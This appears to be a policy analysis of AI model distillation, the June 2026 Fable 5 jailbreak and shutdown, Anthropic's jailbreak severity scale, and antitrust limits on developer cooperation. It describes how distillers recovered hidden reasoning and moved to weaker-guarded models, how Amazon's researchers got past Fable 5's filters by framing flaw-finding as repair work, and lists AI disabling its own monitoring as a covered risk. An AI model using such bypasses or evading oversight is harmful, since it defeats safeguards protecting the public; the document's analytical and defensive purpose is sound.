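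Hashing pieces of each prompt would help. A 40-word prompt contains 36 overlapping runs of five words. If a distiller changes one word in the middle, five runs change, so the two versions share 31 of 41 distinct runs, or about 76%. The companies could treat two prompts as the same if they share more than a set percentage of their runs, for example 60%. This would probably have worked against Alibaba's fixed instruction. But a distiller can have a model rewrite every prompt from scratch, which costs little and leaves few runs intact.

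Short pieces are also easier to guess. Birch could hash millions of common five-word phrases, see which ones appear on Alder's list and reconstruct much of a customer's prompt from the overlaps. If the companies mixed a secret key into the hashes, outsiders could no longer do this, but Birch still could because it would have the key.

Innocent users will produce matches too. Researchers who compare models send the same published test questions to every developer, and many people copy the same popular prompts from the internet. A match therefore justifies reviewing an account, but not banning it. In the Zhipu case, hashing whole prompts would have found nothing, because the two developers received different requests. Hashing pieces of the prompts might have worked if the grading requests repeated the text of the puzzles.

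Descriptions of behaviour reveal less about individual customers. Alder could tell Birch to look for groups of new accounts that run at full capacity and ask only for step-by-step solutions to coding problems. But this would also show Birch how Alder's detection works, and if the description leaked, the distillers would find out too.

### Whether the companies are cooperating

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to The Star, which carried the story as *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). The Forum agreement's definition of a threat includes unauthorised access, so it covers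 distillers who get in through fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic had already written in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services, which helped Anthropic decide who was responsible.

Four months after Bloomberg's report, however, the Just Security article stated that American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation, and attributed this to fear of antitrust law. Its writers had reason to emphasise the gap, because they had developed their own legislative proposal on the subject and support the CATS Act, a bill that would exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. They also acknowledged that the Forum had arranged some sharing.

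A remark that Just Security quoted from Meserole, the Forum's director, largely resolves the conflict. He said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security presented this as testimony, but it isn't in the written statement that Meserole gave a House Homeland Security subcommittee on 4 June, so he presumably said it while answering questions. The written statement is consistent with the remark, since in it he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and added that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable".

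Developers have compared signs of distillation but, at least by that summer, had not agreed as a group on what to do about it. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a list of suspicious addresses and OpenAI closes the accounts, OpenAI has made its own decision. The developers would be countering distillation together if they jointly refused to serve a particular reseller, or agreed to limit new models to trusted customers for the first few months.

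Each developer therefore builds its own defences. Google has measures that can make its answers less useful for training a student model. The three agencies similarly advised developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. In October, Anthropic reported that, in early results, its new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. The safeguards blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

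When one company improves its defences, distillers can move to another company's models. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. Discussing countermeasures with that developer could have helped it prepare, and would have been more useful than sharing a list of Zhipu's old accounts.

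### The government's part

On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promised to encourage American developers to share more information with one another and to help them detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the government would also share what it knew with the companies and help them coordinate. Agencies may be able to see things that developers can't, such as a laboratory's purchases from resellers.

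The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have similar centres for ordinary cyberattacks.

The centre had apparently not begun this work by mid-2026. When Meserole listed existing channels for the subcommittee, he included the developers' direct links to the government, the Forum's agreement and the established industry centres, but no AI centre. In September, the three agencies were still recommending that companies set up intelligence sharing across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

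The proposed centre may not suit distillation warnings. A water company can act on a warning about AI-written malware, but not on one about a laboratory copying Claude. Distillation warnings need to reach developers, cloud companies and payment firms. The Forum's channel already includes the large cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It doesn't include SpaceXAI, although the agencies listed its Grok models among the targets.

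### Protecting revenue or protecting safety

Developers have a commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, because a company that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it and can sell the copy cheaply. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars a year in profit, although The Star attributed this figure to one anonymous person. Google called distillation intellectual property theft and wrote that it doesn't typically put average users at risk. Most of the campaigns Anthropic described tried to copy coding, tool use and reasoning abilities, which customers pay for.

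Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens Anthropic's claim to sympathy over property rights, but it is irrelevant to whether the copied models are dangerous.

The safety argument is that a student learns the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Filters run on the developer's computers and don't come with the answers, so a distiller who collects Claude's solutions to programming problems gets none of Anthropic's protection against malware. Copying also helps foreign rivals, and Meserole warned in testimony that when a distiller releases the student for anyone to download, criminals can misuse it with no safeguards to stop them. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological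 or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject.

There is less evidence about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Just Security reported Meserole's view that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Chinese developers also do their own research, and EconoTimes noted that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

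The two motives would lead developers to share different things. If Alder cares only about revenue, it will help Birch identify a cheap imitator that threatens them both, but it will keep its best defence to itself, because a distiller who gives up on Alder may turn to Birch. It will worry most about copies of its bestselling features, and should object as strongly to an American imitator as to a Chinese one.

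If Alder cares mainly about safety, moving the distiller to Birch achieves nothing, because a dangerous copy of Birch's model is as harmful as one of Alder's. Alder will therefore share its defences as well as its suspicions, including with developers outside the Forum. It will give priority to distillers' attempts to extract biological and hacking skills, even when those skills bring in little money.

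The companies' reported behaviour fits the commercial motive better. They have cooperated on identifying distillers but not on countering them. Bloomberg described the effort as a response to Chinese competitors, although Google had found extraction attempts worldwide. But caution about antitrust law would also explain the lack of joint countermeasures, and the companies may be focusing on Chinese campaigns because those are the largest.

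Anthropic has also published information that a company concerned only with revenue would probably have withheld. Its September report explains how Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into words. Any rival that hides its model's reasoning in a similar way can now test for the same flaw.

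If antitrust law is the main obstacle, an exemption should lead developers to start sharing defences. If they don't, commercial motives will be a much more convincing explanation.

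## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, and a scale for rating jailbreaks

A developer normally decides for itself how to respond to a warning about its model, but in June 2026 the US government intervened after Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Amazon raised the matter with the White House two days after the model's release, and about a day later the government imposed rules that led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone. Much of the dispute was about how dangerous the jailbreak was, which developers and officials had no common way to judge. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum released a rating system in November.

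### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Anyone who got past them might reach hacking abilities that, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had repeatedly called too dangerous for the general public.

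Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in code by presenting the task as ordinary maintenance. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructed the hours that followed Amazon's report, and Anthropic has given the dates of later events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
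| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells administration officials about the jailbreak; at least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, about 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls |
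| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The accounts differ on small points. The Decoder, for example, put the letter at 5:20 p.m. and attached the 90-minute deadline to it.

Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad, but this order barred foreign nationals from both models wherever they lived, including foreign-born Anthropic staff who work with the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) called this the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

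### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Axios described an urgent report that Amazon shared with officials on the Thursday night, and mentioned no earlier warning to Anthropic. But on 18 June Fortune reported that Amazon had "promptly notified Anthropic", and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the jailbreak on a White House call already scheduled about something else. GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, among other officials.

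Amazon probably told Anthropic first. An Anthropic source complained to Axios that officials gave no details of the threat in the 1 p.m. call, while a person familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated problem. Both complaints could be accurate if Anthropic had already heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. In its published account, Anthropic says it worked closely with Amazon to review the report and doesn't complain about a lack of notice. But the only direct evidence is Fortune's article, which apparently relied on people familiar with Amazon.

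Any notice Anthropic got was probably short, since Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to the White House. Amazon may have started testing before the release. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, wrote that a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, evidently Amazon, had found the jailbreak while testing Fable. Even so, Anthropic had far less than the months of notice that a software maker traditionally gets.

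Amazon's statement doesn't settle the question. A spokesperson said that governments often seek advice from a leading cloud provider on security risks and that Amazon doesn't share details of those discussions. That suggests officials asked Amazon for its view, whereas in Fortune's account Jassy volunteered it.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for why Amazon spoke up. Amazon builds its own models, but GeekWire reported that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Shutting down Fable 5 also hurt Amazon, so its researchers' concern was probably genuine, whether or not they had judged the danger correctly.

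Both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but its published terms don't stop a member from reporting its own findings to the government. That gives developers another reason to fear that rivals' findings will hurt them.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Officials worried about the model underneath Fable 5. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

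Anthropic had prepared for attacks like this. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and CyberScoop reported that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The officials mainly objected to how Anthropic responded once Amazon had found something. Axios reported that hours of talks failed to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

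Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it listed, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration.

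Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, a precaution it calls a safety margin. Its later post on the safeguards sorts hacking-related requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised test break-ins, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
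| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Most of Amazon's finding belongs in the low-risk group. In Anthropic's terms, the researchers got into the safety margin without reaching anything the filters were meant to protect. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Weaker models could write the same demonstration, so it probably added little danger, but it was more than the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that Anthropic called it.

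Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, denied that Amazon had found a jailbreak. Anthropic had privately sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

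This also helps explain how the same output could look like both defence and attack. To check that a repair works, a programmer needs a script that triggers the original flaw and fails once the flaw is gone. An attacker can run the same script against an unrepaired system to confirm that the flaw is there.

Moussouris's account is the most detailed public description of the paper, but Anthropic chose her to read it, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The Miami Herald reported that she had told the Washington Examiner the technique bypassed Fable's guardrails to reach the broader abilities of Mythos. Her own post directly contradicts this and is better evidence of what she thinks.

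Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the letter is weak evidence about Amazon's finding, though it is good evidence that defenders valued these models.

### A new filter, and promises to the government

While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

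If Anthropic's analysis is right, the filter seems to have little benefit. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker may therefore still get the same results as Amazon's researchers. The filter could stop someone from using the technique to reach Fable 5's more advanced abilities, although Anthropic found no sign that the technique exposed them.

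The downside for defenders is clearer. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at fixing code. The increase in false alarms fits that prediction, though Anthropic didn't say how large it was. In another post, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding flaws that remain in the software anyway.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

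- It would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
- It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it built in response.
- It would send them its threat reports before publication and join a government clearing house for software flaws, which an executive order of 2 June had set up.
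- It would create teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government research.

Anthropic promised to work with other developers on a common security standard, but it made no matching promise to notify them of significant jailbreaks. The government may therefore learn of a flaw that affects OpenAI's and Google's models before either company does, unless Anthropic also tells the companies directly or through the Forum.

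### How Anthropic's scale works

Jailbreaks will keep turning up, so a government can't sensibly shut down every model that has one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev's proof, published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they could do, which a rating is supposed to estimate.

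In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Scorers determine the level by rating the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
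| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

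Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that gives expert attackers valuable help but takes a prompting specialist a week to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because an attacker who must pick out the few that work is still supplying the expertise.

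The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scorer stops there and rates it CJS-0.

Without this zero rule, a jailbreak that helps nobody could get a high rating merely because it is public, broad and easy to use. Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below, so adding points is roughly like multiplying risk. If each point tripled the risk, for instance, a total of 5 would mean nine times the risk of a total of 3. A zero on one axis would only multiply the risk by one, so the points from the other axes would still count in full.

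*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the draft's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that gets a model to produce a textbook example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website) is CJS-0, because common tutorials include the same example.

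A scorer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons to raise it: a single result is severe enough to require a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick fix; or the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another open one. The rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then lowering it, though the developer could still argue for low scores on the axes. In Gleave's experience, developers do contest the severity of reports.

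Adding the scores can give strange results. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret, narrow and laborious jailbreak that gives experts dangerous new abilities could total 4, while a public, broad and easy one that helps attackers only slightly would total 13. That may be the right order for a developer deciding what to fix immediately, but it is a poor guide to which jailbreak could do the most harm. The scorer can raise the first total but can't lower the second.

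A level also applies to only one model at one time. If Alder tells Birch about a CJS-3 jailbreak, Birch has to score it again on its own model, which may be too weak to give an attacker anything new. If Alder published the technique, its discoverability would rise from the minimum to the maximum that day.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic used Log4Shell to show how a level can change over time. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. It became known in December 2021, and NIST gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Beraud (2024), in *Log4Shell*.

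Anthropic imagined that someone had jailbroken an AI model into finding the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, and then imagined the same jailbreak today. Its rules give these results:

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Probably 4, the maximum: an expert-level result with severe consequences | 0: every scanner detects the flaw |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, more if it finds others | Not needed |
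| Ease of weaponization | Depends on how much prompting it takes | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, the maximum if it is public | Not needed |
| Level | Well above today's if the technique is broad or public; a scorer could raise it in any case | CJS-0 |

Anthropic allows scorers to raise the level for cases like the narrow, secret version from 2021. Its total could be as low as 4, yet it would have given one attacker a way into computers all over the world. An accurate rating therefore depends on raising the level, and two scorers could reasonably disagree about how far.

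The fall to zero doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because the scorer is rating the jailbreak again under new conditions. Log4Shell is still just as dangerous to a company that never repaired it, but using a jailbroken model to find it no longer has any value.

The scale measures the capability a jailbreak adds beyond what other tools offer, including competitors' models. If another developer releases a strong model with weak safeguards, attackers can get capabilities from it that would otherwise require jailbreaking Claude. The capability gain from jailbreaking Claude then falls, even though attackers are better off overall. A low CJS level is a sound reason for Anthropic to spend less effort on a jailbreak, but it doesn't mean the ability is harmless. A government should care about both the level and the harm the ability could do.

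The comparison also has to be fair to the rival. In June Anthropic tested models from OpenAI and Moonshot as well as its own. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks has a reason to look hard for weaker models that can match them, so an outside tester would be more convincing.

### What CVSS got wrong

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Sophos lists the CVSS bands as none, low, medium, high and critical, the same names Anthropic uses.

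FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) divides the information about a flaw into four groups: base, threat, environmental and supplemental. Base metrics describe qualities that stay the same over time and for every user. Threat metrics change over time, and environmental metrics depend on a particular user's systems. If a scorer has only the base metrics, the score assumes the worst about threat and environment.

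In practice, many organisations used the base score alone to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber, a software security newsletter, argues that this score measures severity without showing whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing them at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision framework that accounts for more of the circumstances. Another scoring system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

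The CJS scale avoids one of these problems because its levels change with what attackers can already do, while Log4Shell's base score is the same as it was in 2021. Discoverability also adds some information about the threat, but none of the four axes records whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Anthropic did mention active use in an attack on power grids or banks when it described the most severe class, so a scorer would presumably raise the level in such a case. Anthropic promised to start deploying protections immediately for jailbreaks in that class.

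The scale also doesn't account for where the model is deployed, and Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak can be more serious in some places than in others. On a customer service chatbot it might produce an embarrassing answer, but on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems it could do real damage. This omission seems acceptable for a developer's own use, because a filter for Claude has to protect every customer. It would matter more if customers used the CJS level to decide how worried to be, as many did with CVSS.

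The CJS axes also leave out how many developers' models a jailbreak affects, since breadth covers the number of tasks. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring framework from 0din.ai, does count the affected vendors, which matters especially to rivals.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale by which others judge their models. It would prefer an established security body to own it, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that is already drafting AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias, but the objection is a good one regardless. If each developer and regulator adopted a different scale, they would again argue about what the numbers mean.

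### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum's rating system reduces that risk among the six member companies. Anthropic's July draft named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners. The Forum's version also has the public support of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, which might never have publicly backed a scale with only Anthropic's name on it.

The approach is still recognisably Anthropic's. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) described a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to Anthropic's first three axes. The headline doesn't mention the fourth, discoverability, but this is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it, because the headline may not have had room.

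Moving the scale to the Forum doesn't resolve Resilient Cyber's objection about ownership, because the companies being rated still control it. The scale also covers only cyber threats, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak for biological weapons and the developer who receives the report may still argue about its severity from scratch.

### Whether a scale would have changed the June decision

By Anthropic's rules, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0. Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so the capability gain was zero and the scoring would have stopped there. The government responded to the finding by cutting off access to the model worldwide.

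Anthropic wrote the scale after the shutdown and knew how its own case would come out. The zero rule makes sense, since a jailbreak that provides what anyone can already get doesn't make attackers more dangerous. Still, officials would have had good reason to distrust a zero that Anthropic gave itself. In effect, this happened during the talks on 12 June, when Anthropic's representatives argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same, but the administration went ahead.

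They made that argument after officials had told them the controls were coming, so a scale might have helped by getting the argument made earlier. Amazon could have scored the jailbreak before Jassy spoke to the White House. It had at least some of the evidence it needed, because its researchers had tested an Opus model as well as Fable 5 and Mythos. A low rating from Amazon, an investor and competitor with its own security staff, would have been harder to dismiss than Anthropic's protests. It might also have given Jassy less reason to raise the matter.

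A rating would have helped less with officials whose main concern was Mythos. The CJS scale rates the jailbreak that someone has found, not the abilities that a better one might uncover. A rating of zero would not have done much to reassure an official who took a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards as a sign of larger ones. The official who spoke to Axios wanted models at or above Mythos's level to go through the administration before release, a test based on the model and not on the severity of any particular jailbreak.

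The draft also doesn't specify when a government should act. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for this, but the only response it specified was its own, to the most severe jailbreaks. A scale could have prevented the shutdown more reliably if Anthropic and the government had also agreed beforehand that, for example, the government would not intervene below CJS-3 and CAISI would do the scoring.

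Senator Mark Warner, citing the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic, asked whether national security was the real motive for the decision. The Decoder reported that the escalation may have had more to do with the government's broader relationship with the company than with the security risk. If so, a better rating of the jailbreak would have made the decision harder to defend but changed little else.

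## Antitrust law and the proposed exemption

Even when developers agree on how dangerous a jailbreak is, they have to ask their lawyers whether US antitrust law allows them to act on it together. The CATS Act, which a bipartisan group in Congress introduced in July 2026, would exempt some of this cooperation.

### Why competitors have to be careful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". For example, Alder and Birch can't agree to raise prices together, because customers could then no longer avoid one company's increase by moving to the other. Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that acts alone doesn't break it, but courts can infer an agreement from circumstances. If the heads of safety at Alder and Birch talk every week and both companies then postpone a product, the calls may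 become evidence of an agreement, even if nobody mentioned the product.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are "illegal per se", which means that companies can't defend them by showing that they had good reasons. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* gives price fixing and dividing up a market as examples (Felstead, 2026).

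Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, so an agreement that cost customers $50 million could cost the companies $150 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials don't object to the agreement.

### Three things Alder and Birch might do

Suppose Alder, an AI developer, sends its rival Birch a list of accounts that it has banned for building malware. This is an exchange of information, so a court would apply the rule of reason, and the exchange should pass. The list helps Birch stop criminals, reveals nothing about Alder's prices and leaves Birch free to decide what to do about the accounts.

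The risk depends on what else is in the file. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), lists sharing competitively sensitive information as one of its antitrust concerns. If Alder added each account's spending, or included legitimate companies it was still investigating, Birch could use the file to poach customers or work out Alder's prices.

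If the two companies agree that each will ban anyone the other bans, each gives up its own decision about the people the other bans. Lawyers call an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts outright, mainly those that cut a rival off from something it needs to compete. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

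The outcome would therefore depend partly on who the customer is. A malware gang could hardly sue. A company that distils models is a harder case because it is itself an AI developer, so Alder and Birch would be jointly shutting out a competitor, although one that had broken their terms. A small start-up that Alder had wrongly accused would have the strongest complaint, since losing both suppliers on the same day could ruin it.

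The riskiest of the three acts is an agreement to delay a release. Alder and Birch might both want three more months to finish their filters, but neither wants to wait while the other sells a new model. A joint delay would be an agreement to restrict output, and the Supreme Court has said courts should ordinarily treat such agreements as illegal per se.

Even under the rule of reason, safety would be a weak defence, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers couldn't rely on that.

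The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal agreement between the companies is the most likely to work but carries the most risk, and a plaintiff would use the commitments and checks that make it work to prove that an agreement existed.

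### What the government did about cybersecurity

Companies used to have similar worries about sharing information on hackers with competitors. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, acknowledged that lawyers had been advising companies against sharing it. In a joint statement, quoted by Just Security, the agencies wrote that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

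The statement described how two federal agencies intended to act, but it couldn't stop a customer or a state from suing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the network addresses an attacker uses, or "defensive measures" against an attack, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects companies that help each other prevent or investigate attacks.

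The 2015 Act would probably cover much of what AI developers share about ordinary hackers, including stolen access keys and the addresses of servers that distribute malware. It is less certain that the Act covers jailbreaks. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. A user who talks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent hasn't broken into anything, and the developer's computers still work as before. A lawyer could argue that the user has compromised the system's integrity by getting past its safeguards, but Congress wrote the Act with stolen data and damaged networks in mind.

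Distillation raises a different problem because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Distillers often go further by opening accounts under false identities, but developers' main complaint is that they used the answers in a forbidden way. Felstead sees "some merit" in the view that the 2015 Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but he still recommends that Congress add an explicit AI exemption. Just Security says the Act doesn't cover the current risks.

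The Act is also temporary. In February 2026 Congress extended it to the end of September (Cybersecurity Dive). A stopgap funding bill then moved its expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The obstacle in October was Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

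In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors because they considered them outdated. The guidelines, published in 2000, had given companies some reassurance by including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them.

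The two agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, a research organisation, was among those that urged them to cover AI security. The agencies had issued no guidance on the subject by August 2026.

### What the CATS Act would allow

The bill's full title is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It applies only to six "covered" risks, which an AI system could pose at any stage from development to use.

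| Covered risk | Something it would probably include |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | A military institute copying an American model |
| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent |
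| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | Agents shutting down a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or switch it off | A model that disables its own monitoring |
| AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model that trains a successor nobody can control |
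| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | Russian intelligence using stolen access keys |

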